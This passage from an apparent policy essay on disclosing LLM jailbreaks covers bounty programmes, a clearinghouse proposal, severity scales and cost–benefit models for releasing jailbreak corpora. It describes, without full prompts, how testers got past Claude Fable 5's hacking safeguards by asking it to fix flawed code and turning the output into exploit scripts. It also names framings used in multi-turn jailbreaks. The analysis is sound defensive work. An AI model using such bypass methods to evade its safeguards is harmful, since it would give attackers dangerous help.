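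Shevlane and Dafoe proposed working out, for each piece of knowledge, whether publication would help attackers or defenders more. In slightly condensed form, their questions are:

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other?
2. Could they use it? This depends on whether they would read and understand it, what else they would need, and whether they could turn defensive knowledge into an attack.
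3. Would defenders have got it anyway, and could they use it?
4. How many more people would work on a defence after publication?
5. Does an effective defence exist?
6. How easily can the defence reach everyone who needs it?

The researcher then compares the help to attackers with the help to defenders, and gives the result more weight if the possible harm is greater. The researcher repeats this for each form of release, since a description and a ready-made tool help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and want researchers to consider what would happen if the whole field made the same choice.

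Software flaws do well on these questions because other people are likely to find the flaw, the software's maker can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Locks do badly on them. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building.

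Publishing the full text of a new universal jailbreak for a well-protected model also helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps people most when they can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An expert may need a hundred hours to find such a jailbreak, but anyone can copy and paste it, so the zone includes almost everyone. The developer also gains a lot from seeing the prompt, but a private report would provide the same text, and few other readers could change the model.

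The result is different for a weakly protected model such as Grok 4.5, because capable attackers can easily find universal jailbreaks for it themselves. The result also changes if the researcher publishes only a description of the tactic. Fewer attackers could turn the description into a working prompt, but defenders could still use it to generate training examples.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication is more likely to reduce security in AI than in computer security, mainly because AI misuse often exploits ordinary habits that are hard to patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This concern applies less to jailbreaks themselves, because developers can change closed models centrally, but it applies strongly to the dangerous information a jailbreak may release, because software updates can't protect people from threats such as nerve agents.

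The framework has no numbers, so two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions if they guess differently about how many attackers are in the Goldilocks zone. It also leaves out benefits other than security, such as scientific progress, which Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge could justify publishing something that makes misuse slightly easier.

### Comparing the properties

| Property | Malware sample | Software flaw | Jailbreak |
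|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fix, and how fast? | Scanners can learn to detect it within hours | A patch often removes it completely, within weeks | Partly like both: a developer can block it in days or weeks, but related prompts may still work |
| Does one item work on many systems? | Yes, on computers of the type it was written for | Usually one product, unless many share the faulty component | Often, because competing models can have the same weakness |
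| Does a small change defeat a signature? | Often | No, because a good patch stops every attack on that flaw | Like malware, and rewording a prompt is easier than rewriting a program |
| Does it spread by itself? | Viruses and worms do | No, though a worm can exploit it | No, because someone has to enter it each time |
| How many parties can deploy a defence? | Every antivirus company | The maker writes the patch and users install it | Mostly like a flaw: only the developer can retrain a closed model, but businesses can add their own classifiers |
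| Can researchers disarm it and still use it? | Yes, for studying its code | Yes, by describing it without attack code | Only partly, because the exact wording may be what makes it work |

The times in the first row vary a good deal. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI took one business day to fix two weaknesses that US government testers had found in ChatGPT Agent. Those attacks combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking the agent, so some of the repair was probably ordinary programming. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 returned with new classifiers about three weeks after the government ordered its withdrawal, but that period included government checks as well as technical work.

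The same episode shows why a single report may not be enough. Amazon, which had reported the behaviour in Fable 5, found it in every other leading model it tested, including its own. A private report to Anthropic alone would have left the other developers uninformed.

Jailbreaks differ most from viruses in how they spread. Antivirus researchers were cautious partly because a sample could escape by accident. A jailbreak in a text file does nothing until someone gives it to a model, so whoever stores it needs to think about who can open the file but doesn't need an isolated laboratory. Some prompt injections may be closer to viruses. *Part III*, a post about a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot coding assistant, warned that injected instructions could spread between software projects like a worm.

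Antivirus companies benefited from wide sharing because dozens of them could each add a detection, but far fewer organisations can retrain a leading closed model. The best case for malware-style sharing is that it could help small firms that run open-weight models. Nobody can patch these models centrally, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out. A report to the original developer helps these firms only if the developer passes on a defence and they install it.

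Replacing the harmful request in a universal jailbreak doesn't make it safe to publish. If a researcher replaces a request about nerve agents with one about ginger biscuits, a reader can put the original request back. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over several turns of conversation, took a safer approach. It named the general framings that had worked, such as an academic context, but withheld the exact prompts and offered the full material to researchers on request. As a result, readers can't repeat the experiment from the public files.

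### Old prompts, narrow jailbreaks and universal ones

An old public jailbreak prompt is much like a sample from an old virus collection. Attackers can already get it, developers have had time to block it, and keeping another copy secret achieves little. Defenders can share such prompts fairly freely, but they should first test them against current models, because a list of old prompts that still work is more useful to an attacker than the scattered originals.

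A researcher should also be careful about calling a jailbreak old. *ADVERSA* did not notify any developers, on the grounds that its framings were already in the literature and revealed no new technical weakness. That is reasonable for a familiar tactic, but a new prompt that combines familiar tactics may get past safeguards that block each one separately.

A new narrow jailbreak of one model is closer to an ordinary software flaw. One developer can fix it, few other defenders need the text, and the finder usually loses little by waiting to publish. But even a narrow jailbreak could be worse than a universal one for writing phishing emails if it gets a model to help with an important step in making a weapon.

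A new universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models is most like a zero-day in a component that many products share. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Sharing such a jailbreak as quickly as malware samples are shared would help, provided the early recipients were the affected developers and others who could deploy a defence.

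Once those recipients have blocked the jailbreak and its close variants, it becomes more like a malware sample, useful for testing and training other defences. This will happen later for small firms that are slow to update their chatbots.

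## Who should receive a new jailbreak, and what may its finder publish?

Anyone who finds a new universal jailbreak should first tell the developers who can block it, but they can be hard to reach. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks in August 2026. Their programmes for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks restrict what a finder can say afterwards.

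Suppose a graduate student finds a prompt that gets detailed answers about biological weapons from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The student wants all four companies to block the prompt, would like to be paid, and hopes to publish a paper.

### Reporting to four developers

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty probably won't accept a report of a new jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) opened the programme in March for problems such as prompt injections that hijack another user's agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, with possible case-by-case exceptions, and refers their finders to private programmes.

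OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. In an earlier round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications. To win the full reward in that round, a tester needed one prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation.

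Anthropic has a similar bounty for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a 2025 offer of up to $25,000 for breaking classifiers that the company had not yet released. A separate programme takes cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, so it doesn't help a student with a biology jailbreak.

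Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic, whose general security bounty policy, published in May 2026, excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. The policy doesn't make clear whether its promises to researchers, such as a reply within three business days, apply to these emails.

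| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can use it | Payment | Publishing or telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal, biological | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Restricted by a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Universal, all four weapon types | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
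| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Cybersecurity, Fable 5 only | Anyone | None | Publication allowed once the timing is agreed; finders may tell other affected developers |
| Anthropic's email address | Any | Anyone | None offered | No terms specific to jailbreaks |

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

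Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiments by Peng and colleagues support this claim, at least for attackers who don't adapt. Even if Google can't fix the problem completely, it would benefit from hearing about a prompt that works today.

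Google's feedback tools are a poor substitute for a reporting channel. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal form that doesn't guarantee any action. Both deal with particular responses and leave no room to explain the jailbreak method, which Google would need to know to block similar prompts.

The student could also enter a contest. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for tactics that jailbreak leading companies' models. Contests are better suited to people still looking for a new jailbreak than to someone who already has a dangerous one and wants it fixed this week.

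### What the student would give up by signing

Signing OpenAI's agreement first may prevent the student from warning the other three companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this legally unclear under both companies' bounty terms. The student could reduce the uncertainty by contacting the other companies before signing, but should still check whether the agreement covers earlier findings.

The agreements serve a legitimate purpose by giving the finder a strong reason not to post a universal jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, but this doesn't explain why the finder must stay silent after the fix. Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, so the student might never be able to publish the paper.

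Some people apparently dislike these terms. Commenters on Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had to stay silent and had no recourse if the company rejected their submission. One wrote that the work matched their interests but signing was "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away, but the companies could find out by asking people who start an application and don't finish it.

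OpenAI's $50,000 reward is less generous than it looks. If a tester has a one-in-ten chance of winning it after 100 hours of work, the expected payment is $5,000, or $50 an hour, and the tester will most likely earn little or nothing. OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for the most serious conventional security flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Few reports will earn that maximum, but someone who can find both jailbreaks and conventional flaws has a financial reason to look for the latter.

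Researchers can face an open-ended wait to publish even without a confidentiality agreement. For conventional flaws in its own systems, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, when Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it generally aims to share the details after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they aren't, or once a patch is out. It would be reasonable for Anthropic to accept a deadline too, perhaps a longer one for jailbreaks whose close variants are hard to block.

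### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was a version of the company's Mythos 5 model with stronger safeguards, especially against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested it that week and wrote a report.

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, read the report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

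The public record doesn't fully establish who told the government. Anthropic says only that officials "became aware" of the Amazon researchers' report. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward, according to Tom's Hardware (*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

Unnamed sources identified the partner as Amazon. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon also shared the report itself and that at least five other companies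 called officials too.

Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Fortune (2026) couldn't establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the government asked for feedback. Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's researchers wrote the report, but the claim that Amazon took it to the government, which several news organisations agree on, depends on anonymous sources.

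On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received an order barring all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order didn't give details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

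According to Sacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws. These accounts are largely compatible. Anthropic thought the finding was too minor to justify withdrawing a product, while officials thought any bypass of these safeguards was serious. The two sides had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity, so Anthropic and its partners later drafted a scale.

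Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris seems to have been wrong that the behaviour couldn't be fixed, but at least partly right that a fix would make the model worse for defenders.

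The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also opened the unpaid Fable 5 reporting programme, which has no confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains why this programme is much more open than the one for weapons, and the timing supports them. But Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy about weapons, because nobody can take back a working recipe for a nerve agent once it is published. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers confidential, but not concealing that a jailbreak existed.

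The case also shows a risk of telling a government. Amazon, unlike the student, could reach the Treasury Secretary by phone, but it apparently couldn't control what officials did next. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy had expected export controls. A finder who only wants a prompt blocked may hesitate to tell officials who might shut down the whole model.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

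Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make now:

- **Narrower confidentiality terms.** Finders would keep full prompts and harmful responses secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers.
- **A public grading standard.** An independent expert would hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would count it in published statistics.
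- **Permanent channels for all serious harms.** OpenAI had already made its biology programme permanent a few weeks earlier.
- **Regular sharing between developers.** They would exchange both jailbreak data and ways to block the attacks.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse, where the student would submit the jailbreak once. It would grade the jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo. Afterwards it would pay the student, help with publication, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models.

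This would solve the student's main problem, which is how to tell all four companies about the jailbreak without signing an agreement with one that forbids talking to the other three. The narrower terms would also let the student publish a useful paper that describes the tactic and names the affected models but leaves out the prompt.

Funding would be harder to arrange. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect participating developers to fund the bounties, but don't say who would pay the staff. If each company paid for every confirmed jailbreak of its own models, it would have a reason to dispute the grades. A fixed annual fee would avoid that, but a company with embarrassing statistics could still threaten to leave. The WildList's owner had a similar conflict of interest. The clearinghouse would be harder to pressure if companies committed to fees for several years and foundations provided some of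 the money.

Government funding could bring political pressure too. During the Fable 5 dispute, the administration described the outside expert Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). A clearinghouse whose budget depended on the same administration might be reluctant to call a jailbreak minor.

### Checking people and reports

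The clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submitted a jailbreak. This seems unnecessary for people who only want to report one. They already have the jailbreak, so refusing an anonymous report doesn't make anyone safer, and many finders are hobbyists who use pseudonyms. A jailbreak clearinghouse could accept anonymous submissions, as VirusTotal does, and ask for identification only before it pays a finder or shares other people's material.

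It would also receive many bad reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes technology companies' complaints about a flood of poorly researched, AI-generated reports. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a similar flood, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Staff could automatically screen out many useless jailbreak reports by running each prompt several times on the models it supposedly defeats. Developers would have to give them accounts that monitoring systems wouldn't ban for running these tests.

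Good reports could also overwhelm the clearinghouse. Timm and colleagues found hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, so one team could fill the queue in a day. The clearinghouse would need to group related prompts and pay once for each group. Anthropic already pays similarly for software flaws, with a single bounty when several have the same cause.

Grading the most dangerous reports would still require scarce specialists. Software can detect that a model answered a question about a pathogen, but a specialist has to judge whether the answer was correct and gave more help than a textbook. Some of these specialists work for developers, and they shouldn't grade jailbreaks of their own employer's models.

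### What if it leaked?

A clearinghouse would be an attractive target because it would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models before anyone had blocked them. CARO's members avoided this problem by keeping their own virus collections. VirusTotal's leaked customer list shows that even a well-resourced organisation can lose control of sensitive data.

The clearinghouse could limit the damage by deleting model responses once specialists had graded them, deleting most full prompts after the embargo, and storing finders' names on a separate system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it might also host shared datasets for training classifiers. That would help small developers but require a permanent collection, so a different organisation might be a better host.

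Recipients could leak the material too. If the clearinghouse notified ten developers, staff at all ten would have a prompt that worked on their competitors' models. The clearinghouse could start by sending the full prompt only to companies whose models had failed its tests, and offer the others a general description.

Even a leak from the clearinghouse would probably do less lasting harm than open publication, provided the clearinghouse noticed it. The affected developers would already have the prompts and could make blocking them urgent. Without a clearinghouse, some of these developers would not have heard about the jailbreak.

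Developers may have another reason to stay out of a clearinghouse. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone prove negligence in court. A clearinghouse would create a dated record of this kind. That would put pressure on members to fix jailbreaks, but companies that ignore emailed reports would have the most to lose by joining, so some may join only if a law requires it.

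### Parts that already exist

In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early version that depends on developers' cooperation. FLARE-AI gives the student one place to report to, and CERT/CC has coordinated jailbreak reports before. But it doesn't provide the bounty or specialist grading that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from a clearinghouse.

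The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A member that receives the student's jailbreak could share it with the others under this agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Until it does, the student can't assume that telling one member will warn the rest.

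Independent evaluators have begun to write their own rules. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. The non-profit evaluator Transluce, for example, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026.

Transluce separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness must be reproducible and clearly undesirable, give malicious users meaningful help towards near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. Universal jailbreaks qualify, as do serious weaknesses in safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is genuinely trying to fix the problem and both sides agree to wait longer. If the weakness might affect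 other models, Transluce may tell their developers too.

When a model has a behavioural flaw, such as excessive flattery or manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. If a chatbot tends to encourage users' delusions, for example, early publication could help people choose a safer product and would be of little use to attackers. That reasoning wouldn't justify publishing a prompt that unlocks weapons advice.

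Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix, but the developers of open-weight models can't update every copy. A universal jailbreak of such a model might therefore not meet the definition, even though it is more dangerous to publish. For such cases, Transluce has an exception that lets it withhold information likely to do more harm than good, especially when nobody can patch the model.

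Another exception lets Transluce withhold some attack prompts, even from the developer, to test whether a fix works. The student could do this too. If the company blocks the ten prompts it received but not five similar ones the student withheld, it has probably learned to recognise the examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

### The finder's legal position

The student may have broken the developers' usage policies just by finding the jailbreak, because these policies generally forbid attempts to produce harmful content. The developers could close the student's accounts and perhaps take legal action. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take these steps against people who test its systems in good faith.

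In its security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but it alone decides whether the research qualifies. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the programme but invites people to email them, so the student can't be sure the promise applies. The policy also doesn't include a commitment to keep the student's account open. Losing the account may be more likely than legal action, and it could be a serious penalty for someone in the middle of a research project.

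The conditions suit people looking for software flaws better than they suit academics. Researchers must test for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to Anthropic, which is awkward for an academic testing several companies' models for a paper.

To encourage developers to offer better terms, Transluce's disclosure policy lets it refuse advance notice to those that don't offer a reasonable safe harbour or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. But if Transluce published a serious jailbreak without warning one of these developers, attackers could use it before the developer had a fix. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, it would be better to warn the developer through CERT/CC, which could keep the finder's name out of the report.

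A company offering a safe harbour for jailbreak research should promise not to sue finders or close their accounts, and should allow them to report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. It could require them to use harmless test questions where possible and to keep dangerous answers confidential. The safe harbour would bind only that company, so the student would need similar promises from all four developers. None of the developers could rule out a criminal prosecution.

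## How can a researcher decide what to release, to whom and when?

A finder who has reported a new jailbreak still has to decide what to do with the rest of the corpus. Most corpora mix dangerous prompts with dull ones, so a single decision about the whole file will probably be wrong for part of it. A researcher could work in this order:

1. Separate the layers and run the prompts on current models.
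2. Grade the worst jailbreaks as if they were already public.
3. Send developers any that still work.
4. For each layer, estimate what open release would cost and what it would add for defenders, then do the same for slower or narrower forms of release.
5. Ask someone outside the project to repeat the estimates.
6. Before granting anyone vetted access, write the access rules and a plan for leaks.

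### How severe is the worst jailbreak?

Two weeks after US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that people still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts' work |
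| Breadth | The jailbreak works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

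The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a level: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can raise the result, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, or the reverse, because the first concerns skill at hacking and the second concerns skill at prompting. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify them.

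A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0, even if it is public, easy to use and works on many tasks. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. An SQL injection (a common attack on databases) of the kind found in ordinary tutorials gets level 0, while a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets level 4.

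A researcher should grade a confidential jailbreak twice, once as a secret and once as if it were already public, because publication raises its discoverability score from zero to the maximum. The two grades will be the same for a jailbreak that anyone could find in an afternoon.

### What the scale leaves out

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, several of which sell models that the scale would grade. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that this makes the scale less credible and that an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation, should run it. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, but the companies' conflict of interest is still real.

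The scale also covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on similar scales for other catastrophic risks. Until developers do, a researcher with a biological-weapons jailbreak can use the four questions but will need a biologist to judge the capability gain.

The scale also doesn't cover collections. A thousand low-severity jailbreaks may be more dangerous together than any one alone, because an attacker who fails with one can try the next. Assessors may raise a jailbreak's level if combining it with other unfixed findings makes it more dangerous, but they have no rule for grading a whole collection.

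Anthropic's scale measures breadth by the number of tasks a jailbreak unlocks, not the number of models it works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and does count models. The share of vendors affected makes up 25% of the score and the share of models 15%. The other 60% is split equally between how many subjects the jailbreak works for and how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that works on all five vendors tested scores two points more than one that works on only one, before counting the extra models. But the formula has no separate term for what attackers could get elsewhere, so a researcher might reasonably use both scores.

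Even a perfect severity score wouldn't show how many people will use a jailbreak. CVSS, a standard severity score for software flaws, has had the same problem for years. Resilient Cyber cites research that found CVSS scores alone were no better than chance for choosing which flaws to fix first. Defenders now often combine them with EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need data from developers' logs.

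A researcher can't decide what to publish from a severity score alone. Failure-First, a small research project, proposes a 12-point score with thresholds tied to levels of disclosure. Such thresholds are convenient, but they can't reflect how much a particular release would help defenders.

### A simple calculation

A researcher can estimate the cost of a release by multiplying four numbers:

**cost = extra attackers × chance that each succeeds × days the prompts keep working × harm per successful attacker per day**

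Extra attackers are people who would use the release to do harm and would not otherwise have had a working jailbreak. The harm includes only what they couldn't have done with other tools, so a jailbreak that doesn't make attackers more capable also adds no harm by this measure.

A researcher deciding whether to publish a jailbreak should compare publication with the next best way of sharing it, rather than with silence. Suppose someone posts a prompt that gets the ginger-biscuit recipe out of Crumb. Fifty people who couldn't have got the recipe alone try the prompt, and 40% of them succeed. The prompt works for six days, and each successful person costs the bakery $2 a day in lost sales, so the total cost is 50 × 0.4 × 6 × $2, or $240. If other bakeries save $500 of testing because they saw the post, publication seems worthwhile. But if the finder could have emailed them the prompt, they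 would have saved the same $500 without the $240 of harm.

The three collections below are invented, and all their numbers are illustrative. The defensive gain is the extra benefit to defenders from open release once developers have received the prompts privately.

| | Old prompts | Competition entries | Five new universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attackers | 40 | 300 | 20 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 2% | 10% | 50% |
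| Days the prompts keep working | 200 | 30 | 14 |
| Harm per successful attacker per day | $50 | $200 | $10,000 |
| **Cost of open release** | **$8,000** | **$180,000** | **$1,400,000** |
| **Defensive gain** | **$60,000** | **$240,000** | **$50,000** |

The first collection contains 2,000 prompts from 2023 and 2024. The researcher has tested them on the leading models and none works any more, but a few may still work on small firms' neglected chatbots. If 30 teams each save 40 hours of collecting prompts, at $50 an hour, the gain is $60,000. The cost would have to be more than seven times higher to cancel that gain, so the researcher can publish this collection openly.

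The five universal jailbreaks unlock detailed weapons advice from well-protected models. The $10,000 figure is based on a one-in-a-million chance, per successful attacker per day, of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Nobody has measured that chance, but open release adds so little benefit over a private report that it would be worthwhile only if the chance were below about one in 28 million. The researcher can therefore decide against publishing these prompts now without a precise estimate.

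The competition entries are the hard case. There are 50,000 of them, and labels mark the 1,000 or so that worked. Assuming 300 extra attackers, open release comes out $60,000 ahead, but each additional attacker adds $600 to the cost, so the result reverses above 400. No study has counted the extra attackers that a corpus like this attracts, and an estimate could easily be wrong by far more than a third.

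### Changing the form of release

The researcher may be able to avoid depending on that number by releasing the competition entries differently:

| Form of release | What changes | Cost | Defensive gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, immediately | Nothing | $180,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Open, after a 60-day embargo | Prompts work for 5 days instead of 30 | $30,000 | $210,000 | $180,000 |
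| Open, without success labels | Each attacker's chance falls from 10% to 2% | $36,000 | $120,000 | $84,000 |
| Vetted access | Extra attackers fall from 300 to 30 | $18,000 | $140,000 | $122,000 |

The embargo is better here because developers fix most of the prompts in the meantime, while defenders lose only a little by waiting. It is also safer when the number of attackers is uncertain. Each extra attacker now costs $100, so the cost would exceed the gain only if there were more than 2,100 of them.

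However, the embargo helps only if developers use it to make fixes. If they fix nothing, the prompts still work for 30 days after release and the cost returns to $180,000. The researcher should rerun the prompts on the last day of the 60-day embargo. If many still work, the researcher could withhold those and publish the rest.

Removing the labels makes an attacker search through 50,000 entries, but it also halves the benefit to researchers, who need labels to compare defences. A determined attacker could recreate the labels by running every prompt, so removing them protects less than it seems to if testing is cheap. It may be better to publish the failed prompts openly and share the successful ones only with vetted recipients.

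The figures for vetted release are based on 40 teams each saving 80 hours, minus $20,000 for handling applications. The estimate of 30 extra attackers comes from a one-in-ten chance that the set leaks to the 300 people who would have misused an open version. That chance is about right if each team has a one-in-400 chance of leaking the set. If each has a one-in-50 chance, at least one leak is more likely than not. If the keeper admits hundreds of teams, a leak may be so likely that vetting only delays the set becoming public.

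The researcher should estimate the harm from releasing each layer of the corpus separately. If a weapons prompt works for 14 days but the advice it produced stays useful for ten years, the longer period makes the estimated harm about 260 times as great. The researcher should delete those responses, or let a specialist grade them first.

The number of days a jailbreak keeps working can also be a misleading measure of harm. A fraudster may need the jailbreak every day, but someone who wants a weapons recipe can copy the answer in one evening. Cutting the prompt's working life from 14 days to two may prevent most of the fraud but very little of the weapons risk. For the most dangerous prompts, the developer has to finish the fix before anyone publishes.

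An average cost of $1.4 million might mean many small frauds or a tiny chance of a catastrophe. Researchers who would accept the first might reasonably refuse the second, and they should say so openly instead of raising one of the other numbers until the calculation gives the answer they want.

### Who should check the estimates?

A researcher who wants to publish can easily underestimate how many attackers will read the corpus. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies and universities, proposes that conference reviewers check whether authors have thought seriously about the consequences of their work. A separate group with broader expertise would decide whether a risky paper needed special handling.

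The separation lets authors be candid about risks. If reviewers reject papers because the authors listed serious risks, later authors will list fewer. Partnership on AI therefore warns against judging a paper's danger only from its authors' account. For a jailbreak corpus, the outside reviewer could fill in the four numbers before seeing the researcher's estimates. If one estimates 30 attackers and the other estimates 3,000, they know which number to discuss.

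Under the recommendations, authors should also focus on the capability their work adds, and discuss it at a length proportionate to the contribution. A corpus of familiar prompts might need a paragraph, while a program that finds new universal jailbreaks would need a full review. But a small addition can sometimes matter a great deal. Sorting 50,000 public prompts, for example, may save a beginner weeks of work even though it creates no new jailbreak.

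For papers that pose a significant risk, the options include redacting parts of the research, releasing it in stages and limiting code to vetted people. Partnership on AI wants to keep such measures rare, because openness lets people use research and find its problems. It also acknowledges that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding material for safety or to protect its products. A written estimate would help, since others could at least see which assumption led to the restriction.

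Some details of the review should stay private, because a published list of the most dangerous prompts, with reasons, would be a guide for attackers. The researcher can publish the form of release, the general reasons for it and the date of the next review without identifying the entries that caused concern.

A review board's advice may also have little force. An American biosecurity board once recommended redacting parts of some research, then reversed its decision after seeing a revised manuscript. Partnership on AI notes that, because of the reversal, nobody knows whether the scientists and journals would have followed the original advice. A conference should settle how a jailbreak corpus will be released before it accepts the paper, because it has less power over the corpus afterwards.

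### Running vetted access

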